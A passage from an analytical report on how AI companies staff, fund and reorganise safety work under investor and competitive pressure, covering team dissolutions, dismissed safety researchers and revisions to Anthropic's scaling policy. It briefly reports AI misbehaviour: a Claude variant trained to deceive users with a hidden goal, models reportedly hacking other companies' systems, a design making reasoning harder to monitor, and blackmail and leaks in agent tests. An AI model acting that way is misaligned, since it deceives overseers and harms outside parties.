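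Practitioners were also short of time and money. Deng and colleagues report that they often have to work within timelines and budgets set by model developers or product teams. Participants in interview studies by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025) named unreasonable deadlines as a main obstacle. They knew how to analyse a system for bias in depth but could only check it superficially. People in many studies also met resistance from leaders when their work would cost money or delay a launch. The main risk of putting safety staff inside other teams is that the manager who decides how long a test may take is also responsible for launching on time.

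Crockett and colleagues (2021) found that people in small businesses and start-ups understood why they should test their models for bias, but that the struggle to survive limited how much of it they could do. Large technology companies more often had dedicated teams for this work. OpenAI and Anthropic now have far more money than the firms in that study, though they still work at roughly a start-up's pace.

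Vaast (2025) interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought companies had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. In early studies, developers tended to test for fairness only after a public incident or because one colleague cared about it. By 2024 and 2025, researchers were finding teams that considered bias while still deciding what problem a model should solve. Some companies had also begun to judge employees partly on how well they documented their models. These changes suggest that safety work inside other teams can last if it becomes a routine part of the job.

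Hadley and colleagues (2024) proposed central "algorithm review boards", modelled on the boards that approve medical research. Such boards remain rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority, resources or a role in everyday development.

This evidence has weaknesses. Most of it comes from people describing their own department, and few people think their department has enough staff. The number of studies that mention a problem does not show how bad it is. Deng and colleagues also do not compare the three arrangements directly. Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applications. The reviewers call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where they think the pace and the stakes may produce different problems.

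### Reorganisations since 2023

Microsoft's ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020, helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them to other teams, leaving about seven, and it laid off the rest in March 2023 during a round of 10,000 job cuts. According to the newsletter Platformer, a vice-president had told the team that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. Former members of the ethics team said their job had been to turn those rules into designs.

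Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members joined the group building generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe AI and that spreading these people out would help the work grow with the company's needs. Google gave a similar reason in April 2024, when it moved responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wanted them closer to the people building the models.

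OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff most often. Miles Brundage, who led its AGI Readiness team, resigned five months after the company closed Superalignment. His team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, and Business Insider reported that OpenAI would disband it and spread its members across the company. According to Fortune (2024), Brundage complained of growing restrictions on what he could publish, and thought that AI companies do not by default give safety the attention it deserves.

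OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 (Çıtak, 2026, *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*). It had set up the small team in 2024 to promote its mission to staff and the public. A spokesperson called the change a routine reorganisation. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and then resigned in July, according to Gizmodo.

That same month, Chen put all of OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. In a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), Chen told staff that the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions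 about models and launches.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denied this in a statement added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had described much the same division of work, so the two may partly disagree about what counts as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to studying self-improving AI.

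Moving safety teams around the company can also disrupt their work. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation when those models were found to have hacked other companies' systems.

OpenAI closed three safety teams in less than two years. This is hard to square with the idea that a company's identity directs its spending, because identity should protect a safety team from closure better than it protects the team's compute. The difficulty remains even though OpenAI also created at least three safety teams after 2022 and reporters are more likely to notice closures than openings. Microsoft and Meta, which were not founded to make AI safe, did much the same as OpenAI. Identity may have offered little protection because the companies moved most of the people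 and said the work would continue, which gave staff who might have protested against the end of safety research less to object to.

### The argument over separate teams

The case for dissolving a separate safety team rests partly on working relationships. Several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping Superalignment apart from OpenAI's other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Researchers who share a team and a deadline with safety staff may be quicker to trust their warnings. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can become a place where warnings get filed and forgotten, since the people who write the assessments don't build the models. Many security departments have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

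A separate team also does not guarantee resources, as Superalignment's experience showed. A company can still stop a release when its safety staff work under research leaders. OpenAI cancelled Astra 6.1 in September 2026, two months after the merger, because the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. However, a model that ignores instructions is also a bad product, so the sales team may have had few objections.

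One argument against spreading safety staff across other teams is that it weakens their position in budget decisions. The head of a separate safety team can ask for more compute, complain when the request is refused, and resign publicly if the refusals continue. When safety staff are spread among ten teams, each manager asks for compute for many purposes. Even conscientious managers are unlikely to put safety first, because they have other results to deliver.

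Spreading safety staff across teams also makes cuts hard to see. Suppose a company has 30 safety engineers, three in each of ten product teams, and during a busy quarter every manager moves one of them to other work. The company has lost a third of its safety staff, although nobody decided to cut safety. If the 30 had worked in one team, moving ten of them would have needed an executive's approval, and the team's head would have objected. An outsider could not count the loss either. Anthropic's claim that safety is part of the work of all its key teams is hard to check for the same reason.

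Researchers who change teams can sometimes continue their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who counted the departures of 2024, told Goldman that some of Superalignment's remaining members had moved to teams where they were permitted to do similar work. But they now needed permission from managers who had other goals.

Whether safety staff should work within product teams or in a separate team probably depends on the kind of safety work. Product teams have their own reasons to want misuse filters and tests for unreliable behaviour, so people doing this work may gain more from being close to the product than they lose in independence. But no product team needs research on controlling much more capable models this year, and without a separate team there may be no one to request compute for it.

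### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Safety staff with no veto have to persuade people, so it matters how freely they can argue. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

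Korbak and Balesni had also been arguing about how OpenAI designs its models. Many safety researchers rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, to catch misbehaviour. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that Astra passes information from later layers of its network back to earlier ones, so it can do more thinking before it writes anything. This seems to make the model more capable for its cost and harder to monitor. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder for people to monitor. Pachocki, its chief scientist, shared the general worry but said that Astra's computation was at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's. The three researchers wanted developers to agree on limits, which would have meant giving up some gains in capability.

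After The Information published an article about Astra's design in September, OpenAI looked for the source. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher. The company suspected all three of leaking its model designs. A week later, it called them to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

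OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired anyone "for raising safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

The three fired researchers give a different account. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The reason given for Wang's firing was reading an executive's email. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three reply that OpenAI had given Wang access to the inbox for recruiting, that its IT staff failed to remove the access when Wang asked,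 and that Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to The Information and say that its article damaged their negotiations with other companies.

Neither account settles the matter. Disappearing messages gave OpenAI a reason to be suspicious, though many people use them out of habit. The company had also tolerated considerable public criticism. On 11 September, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. However, OpenAI dismissed the three researchers on the same day and gave them different reasons, while all three were pressing for the same commitments. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, sharply criticises the company but accepts that it may have legal and ethical reasons for saying so little. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety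 Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI had already fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he described as sharing a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but in mid-November the company announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. It had also told staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included preserving people's ability to monitor its models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives still asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

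Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could weaken its safety staff when they compete for resources. The three wrote that colleagues no longer knew what was allowed, and asked the company for rules on working with outside organisations. Without such rules, a cautious researcher will talk to outsiders less. At the University of Minnesota, units with outside advisory boards did better when money was short, while seats on internal committees made no difference. If the same is true of AI developers, safety staff who are afraid to talk to outsiders lose the support that would help them most when compute is scarce.

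## Founding missions under pressure from investors and rivals

Anthropic could act on its safety mission at little cost while it was small. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, so delaying a model put few sales at risk. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was $16.3 billion, and rivals and investors were watching every release. Its decisions since early 2025 are therefore a better test of whether its identity directs its actions. OpenAI is the natural comparison because it also began with a public mission and became a large business earlier.

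### Why Anthropic builds the models it worries about

Anthropic's founders wanted a company that put safety first, but they thought that to lead on safety it had to build advanced models as well as produce theory and papers, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* explained in July 2023. At the time, the company's researchers were working on a version of Claude that would deceive its users while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. They wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. The experiment required a model capable enough to hide its goal.

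The chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a second argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Many developers can now build powerful systems, so he thinks how carefully each developer works matters a great deal.

Anthropic's legal purpose similarly emphasises building AI, with responsibility as a condition on how it does so. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Willison (2026) quotes its certificates of incorporation, in which that benefit has been, since 2021, to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI".

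Anthropic therefore has a hybrid identity on paper. Because its founders set it out before they had much revenue to protect, it is better evidence than anything the company has said since about its spending. But the company can also use its founding case to justify almost any release on safety grounds. The earlier predictions avoid this problem: a rival's progress alone should not make the company reduce the share of its spending that goes to safety or weaken its framework, and an ambiguous safety finding should be enough to delay a product.

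### Ten days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei on Slack that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then days from release, could help someone make a biological weapon if it lacked the right safeguards. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025).

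Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room* summarises TIME's later report on how Anthropic dealt with the problem. Five members of the frontier red team, who look for dangerous abilities in new models, were at a conference in Santa Clara, California, when they received the results of a controlled trial. They ran back to their hotel and spent hours on the data, but still could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic held it back for ten days.

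Identity theory predicts this response. The company accepted a delay while racing its rivals, even though the finding was uncertain and outsiders were unlikely to hear of it. A company whose stated mission was decoupled from its practice would not have done so.

The ten-day delay was cheap, though. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.2 billion, or about $6.6 million a day, and its older models kept selling while the new one waited. Even if a tenth of that revenue had depended on the new model, the delay would have cost less than $7 million. The possible harm was also frightening, although the evidence for it was uncertain. Managers at a company with no safety identity might also wait ten days if their staff mentioned bioweapons, even if only because they feared lawsuits. To tell whether safety identity or these other incentives explain the delay, we would need to see how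 a rival responded to a similar result.

### Two changes to the scaling policy

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The original version required a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), for each level of model capability. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

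The company first applied the third level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 requires filters to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and stronger protection against theft. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that the company was not certain the model posed a severe biological risk but could not rule it out (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Anthropic again acted on an ambiguous result, but this time the burden was lasting, since the filters have to run for as long as people use the model.

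Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The previous version required protection against all attackers inside the company except highly sophisticated ones under a state's influence. Version 2.2 extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's influence. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its online history of the policy.

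Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The biological threat it had in mind was large numbers of people using an unguarded model. They would be more likely to get one by bypassing the filters than through a theft, and few employees could carry out a theft anyway. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been just as good a year earlier, and it includes no new evidence that Claude was less dangerous. The timing makes it look as if Anthropic lowered the standard to fit the launch.

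A second change drew more criticism. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that when Claude Opus 4 came out, the policy had capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed early-warning tests the company had also promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the company could not change its commitments whenever it liked, because changes needed the board's approval. Anthropic's changelog records the dropped promise under March 2025, but the summary on its web page leaves it out.

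In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the central commitment. Version 3.0 separates the company's plans, which it will pursue whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following on its own. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (also quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). A board member wrote that the company should avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

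Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, mostly those involving "highly capable" models. For now, this means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of every competitor | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
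| All competitors at or near this level have strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The policy does not list the last situation, but it follows from the others. The original policy would have required Anthropic to pause in that situation if its own safeguards fell short. A pause then would probably also lose the most customers. Anthropic's July 2026 version still included the appendix on competitors.

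The company defended the change on safety grounds, arguing that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In a post the same day, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests had proved ambiguous, that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could meet the highest security levels alone. It could have kept the old structure and defined those levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine the policy's spirit.

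Even so, the rewrite counts against identity theory. Anthropic relaxed its framework and gave competition as a main reason, without new evidence that its models were less dangerous. If anything, the evidence had got worse, because Claude now passed most of the quick biological tests and the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. A defender of the theory could reply that the prediction was about a rival's release, and that no single release prompted the rewrite. But AI developers release models so often that almost any policy change will follow one within a few months, so Anthropic's own explanation is better evidence than the timing.

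Anthropic wrote that it had been able to meet ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but that this might not remain true of higher levels. So it dropped its commitment to pause before the required safeguards became expensive. An identity that requires a company to keep up with careless rivals cannot protect its safety work from competition with them. Supporters of the founding case may still be right that a lone pause could make the world less safe.

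The new policy does have some force inside the company. Anthropic must publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. It hopes this will help with work that conflicts with commercial priorities and needs sacrifices from several teams. In April 2026 it also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, though this does not commit it to pausing.

### When GPT-6 Astra won customers

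OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and businesses adopted it quickly. On the expense platform Ramp, it soon accounted for about 13% of companies' AI spending, against 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow the improvement of its models. A week later, Reuters cited three sources in reporting that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its initial public offering to counter OpenAI's momentum (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). One source said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. Others described a debate over how to balance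 spending on new models against profitability, because rising interest rates had made investors care more about when profits would arrive.

This episode doesn't contradict identity theory, because nothing in the report suggests that Anthropic cut the share of its resources devoted to safety or relaxed its framework. The company was considering a release, which its founding rationale had always allowed. But the report does show how investors can affect the competition for resources. In the debate the sources described, new models and profits competed for the company's money, while safety was treated as something to check before a launch.

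Amodei had asked for a slowdown across the industry, and thezvi concluded from the prospectus in October that Anthropic would not slow down alone. By then the company had released Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available. But in November, soon after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced the training delay mentioned earlier, of at least six weeks (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Its shares were up 8% at the time (Financial Times figures, cited in HuffPost Greece, *Anthropic*). Investors apparently did not panic at the delay, though newly listed shares move for many reasons.

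### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). In the prospectus, it had to explain its mission to investors who mainly wanted a return. It defined its "Company Purpose" as developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, and used the term 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

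Anthropic also warned that pursuing this purpose might lead it to make decisions that go against investors' expectations. Managers who planned to abandon the mission would have had less reason to write this. But the warning also gives the company a legal defence if a delay hurts the share price, so it would be worth including even if nobody expected to act on it.

Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its business depends on releasing new models frequently. According to the newsletter thezvi, it also expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can help build the next ones. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic admitted its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, criticised the company in CBS News' *Anthropic's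 IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* for asking investors to fund a race in which capability could outpace safety. In thezvi's view, Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal company. Anthropic's silence about what it spends on safety research, described earlier, is consistent with that reading.

Anthropic had ample money when it listed. It earned about $1.80 for every dollar it spent on compute in the first half of 2026, and more than $2 by June, according to *The big takeaways and big questions from Anthropic's S-1* (Kahn, 2026). At the end of June it held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments.

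The company has also committed to more than $70 billion in compute purchases and leases over the next 12 months, and more than $450 billion by 2030, according to Business Today. Most of its customers pay by use and can leave at any time, whereas many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists this mismatch among the main risks. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. If sales stopped growing, revenue would not cover the next 12 months of compute commitments, and the company would have to draw on its reserves or make cuts.

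Identity theory's first prediction is that in such a shortage, safety work at a company like Anthropic would be cut less than other work, but so far Anthropic has not had to choose between them.

Delays have become more expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in about $183 million a day. If a tenth of its revenue depended on a new model, a ten-day delay like the one in February 2025 would now cost about $180 million, compared with less than $7 million then.

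### Who can overrule whom

Public shareholders cannot force Anthropic to change course because the founders jointly hold a majority of the ordinary vote through one special share. Issuing more ordinary shares cannot dilute that majority. An investor who wanted faster releases or less safety research would have to persuade the founders or sell, and a hostile buyer could not take over the company by buying its shares.

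The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint most of Anthropic's directors, which makes it a check on the founders as well as on investors. It gains influence if most of the founders leave. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the company's risk report when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to ask for an outside review of these reports.

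Critics doubt this is enough. The newsletter thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trust was also slow to use its powers. Anthropic's general counsel had told TIME that the trust would choose three of five directors by November 2024, but the following May Obsolete found only four directors in total on the company's website. The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik asks what would happen if the trustees decided the founders were no longer devoted to safety. He compares the Company Purpose with Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", which in his view gave way to commercial impulses.

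The trust and the founders' share determine who decides how much to spend on safety, but neither guarantees any amount. Those people still have reasons to care about the share price. The founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. A lower price would also make it harder to raise money for compute and to keep employees who hold shares.

The share structure also delays the founders' loss of control, perhaps for many years. That loss would show whether Anthropic's safety identity is more than its founders' preferences.

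### Financial pressure and injuries at work

Research on workplace accidents suggests how financial pressure could affect safety spending even if shareholders never vote on it. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw combined injury records from individual American workplaces with the accounts of the companies that owned them. Injury rates rose with a company's debt and when its cash flow suddenly fell, and they dropped when cash flow improved.

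The results on cash flow are more convincing, because a badly managed company might have both heavy debts and many accidents, but a sudden change in its cash has less to do with how well it is run. Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies with higher injury rates were worth substantially less, so firms that cut safety to save cash were not obviously serving their shareholders.

*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, 2017) examines stock market pressure using injury records from the US workplace safety regulator. It compares companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness in the first group, a rate about 12% higher than the one in 27 in the second. The companies that just reached their targets also had heavier workloads and made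 unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which managers can reduce at short notice.

This comparison cannot prove that the targets caused the injuries, because an unexpectedly busy quarter could raise both profits and accidents. But the link was stronger where unions were weaker and where a company's insurance premiums depended less on its injury claims, as one would expect if managers cut safety when they faced little penalty for it.

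Workplace injuries are common, and employers have to record them, so cuts to safety spending soon show up in the injury figures. Serious AI accidents are rare and would mostly hurt outsiders, which could make cuts more tempting for an AI developer than for a factory. But Anthropic has far more cash than the financially constrained firms that Cohn and Wardlaw studied, and it is limited by compute as much as by money.

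As a listed company, Anthropic now faces analysts' forecasts, and its margins are thin enough for a small spending cut to matter. It made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. By the rough estimate given earlier, cancelling all the compute for its safety research would have halved that loss. Anthropic's adjusted figures, which exclude share-based pay, look much better, and if analysts focus on those, the temptation to cut safety research is weaker.

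### OpenAI's change of purpose

OpenAI's founders announced a research laboratory in 2015 that would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Because of the cost of compute, it created a for-profit arm in 2019 with capped returns for investors, and took $1 billion from Microsoft that year. ChatGPT, released in November 2022 as a research preview, turned OpenAI into a consumer business within months. In 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic.

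The order of events suggests that OpenAI's stated identity followed the change in its business rather than directing it. In its tax filing for 2023, OpenAI's non-profit still described its mission as building AI that safely benefits humanity, without the need for a financial return. In the filing for 2024, it dropped both the word "safely" and the clause about financial return. By then ChatGPT had been on the market for more than a year, and the Superalignment team had been formed and disbanded.

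OpenAI's safety practices also changed under competition. According to Obsolete's article on Anthropic, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had shortened safety testing from months to days. That month OpenAI also revised its safety framework. The new version allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

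Anthropic made a similar concession to competition ten months later, so both it and OpenAI ended up with frameworks in which a rival's carelessness is a reason to promise less. Identity theory would predict that the two companies differ on this question, given why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Anthropic did hold out longer, and it specified situations in which it would still delay.

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman confirmed that OpenAI would not list its shares that year, saying that concerns about AI safety made it a bad time to go public. Caskey and Ozel's results give this reason some support, since a private company has no quarterly forecasts to beat. But OpenAI still needed investors. In October it was moving quickly to secure their commitments before Anthropic's listing, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. It told investors that its annualised revenue would reach $70 billion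 by the end of the year. It had also cut some of its prices to increase usage.

Postponing a share sale does not move compute or staff to safety work, and it costs little if private investors will supply the money instead. OpenAI had already filed to go public and was considering a listing in 2027, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*. Altman may have meant what he said, but a company would have made the same choice if it was alarmed by that summer's incidents or wanted to see how investors received Anthropic first.

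The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Altman warned at a New York Times conference that the race could encourage excessive risk-taking. He also questioned whether OpenAI and Anthropic fully understood each other's safety practices. If they do not, neither company can reliably judge whether the other's safeguards are weak enough to justify relaxing its own.

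## Safety and defensive work that also earns revenue

A safety proposal's chance of funding depends a good deal on how it would affect the company's income. When the work would make a model easier to sell, its advocates can usually find a sponsor easily.

### Four effects on income

Work that makes a model follow instructions, behave reliably and give fewer false answers improves the product. The best-known example is training on human preferences, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, proposed in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In January 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI made the preference-trained models the default for its business customers and later used the method for ChatGPT. After that,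 anyone requesting compute for preference training could cite sales as a reason to provide it.

Sales can also depend on safety work that customers may not notice. A bank will not send its records to a developer with poor security, and a law or the developer's own safety framework may forbid a release without misuse filters. In April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company would not put models of this class on general sale until it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. In June it released one, Claude Fable 5, with filters that blocked most hacking work. Anthropic could not sell a finished model widely until the filters were ready, so its sales staff presumably wanted them as much as its safety staff did.

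Some safety work opens a new market, though few projects find paying customers as quickly as Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning code for security flaws. In February 2026 the company's frontier red team tried out the tool and found more than 500 flaws. Ten weeks later Anthropic offered it to all its enterprise customers, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Vulnerability Scanner in Enterprise Beta* (2026). Customers pay for the text the model reads and writes during a scan.

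Safety work that only delays or restricts development has no such ally. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed wanted limits on model design that would have cost very little, but research leaders would have had to give up a more efficient model. By the time the company told staff that it agreed with the researchers' aim, customers were already using Astra.

A single project can have more than one of these effects. If a test for deception shows that a model lies to customers about having finished their code, fixing the problem improves the product. If the test finds deception only in situations no customer will meet, the result may do nothing except delay a launch.

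### Safety scores and general capability

If more capable models automatically did better on safety tests, a company could report progress on safety without paying for any safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how often safety scores rise with capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on a dozen tests, then correlated those scores with the models' results on safety tests.

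About half of the safety tests largely tracked capability. The correlation with capability was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers in conversation match what people prefer. This result supports an argument Ren and colleagues examine, that aligning models with people's preferences about code and summaries amounts to "business alignment". Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, was negatively correlated with capability, at between -0.28 and -0.43. The correlations were below -0.8 on a test that marks models down for knowledge useful in making weapons, because more capable models had more of that knowledge.

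Those models are now old, but Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, that the overlap depends on the test. They ran 53 models on 56 tests and kept the 48 with usable results. Models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with their capability than with their rankings on other tests of the same kind, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result that developers report for a new model, correlated more with reasoning than with other measures of bias. Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which annoys customers, so developers have a commercial reason to get the balance right.

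Results are similarly mixed for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that models with more general knowledge completed more retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (-0.44). The second correlation weakened to -0.16 when the researchers expanded the group from 21 models to 40. They also found that, on one test, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 models.

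Safety involves more than one ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses the results of 134 models on eight safety tests and finds that three separate abilities explain 77% of the variation, whereas one explains 47%. A company could therefore improve its models' refusals because customers want that, and report a higher safety score, without doing anything to reduce blackmail by its models.

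A safety gain is still real when it overlaps with capability. For example, a model that gives fewer wrong answers about medicines is safer to use, whichever team improved it. But safety researchers have less reason to spend their own budget on problems that stronger models will improve on anyway. Ren and colleagues advise them to choose problems that will persist or get worse as models grow.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to defenders

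The largest sums AI developers have publicly pledged under the heading of security are for defensive work, which means using AI to protect other people's systems from attack.

| | Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Pledge | Up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and $4 million in cash | $1 billion in subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships |
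| Period | Until the research preview ends | Six months |
| Recipients | 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software | Water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers |

Anthropic gave $2.5 million of the cash to two open-source security programmes through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Anyone may use open-source code, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June, and in August it set up a $35 million fund for open-source security. It will also pay out this fund in credits, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Cash therefore makes up about 3% of the $139 million in these pledges.

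OpenAI launched Daybreak, its set of security tools, in May. About 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it by September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that OpenAI gave no list price for what it was subsidising, so outsiders can't work out how much help the $1 billion will buy.

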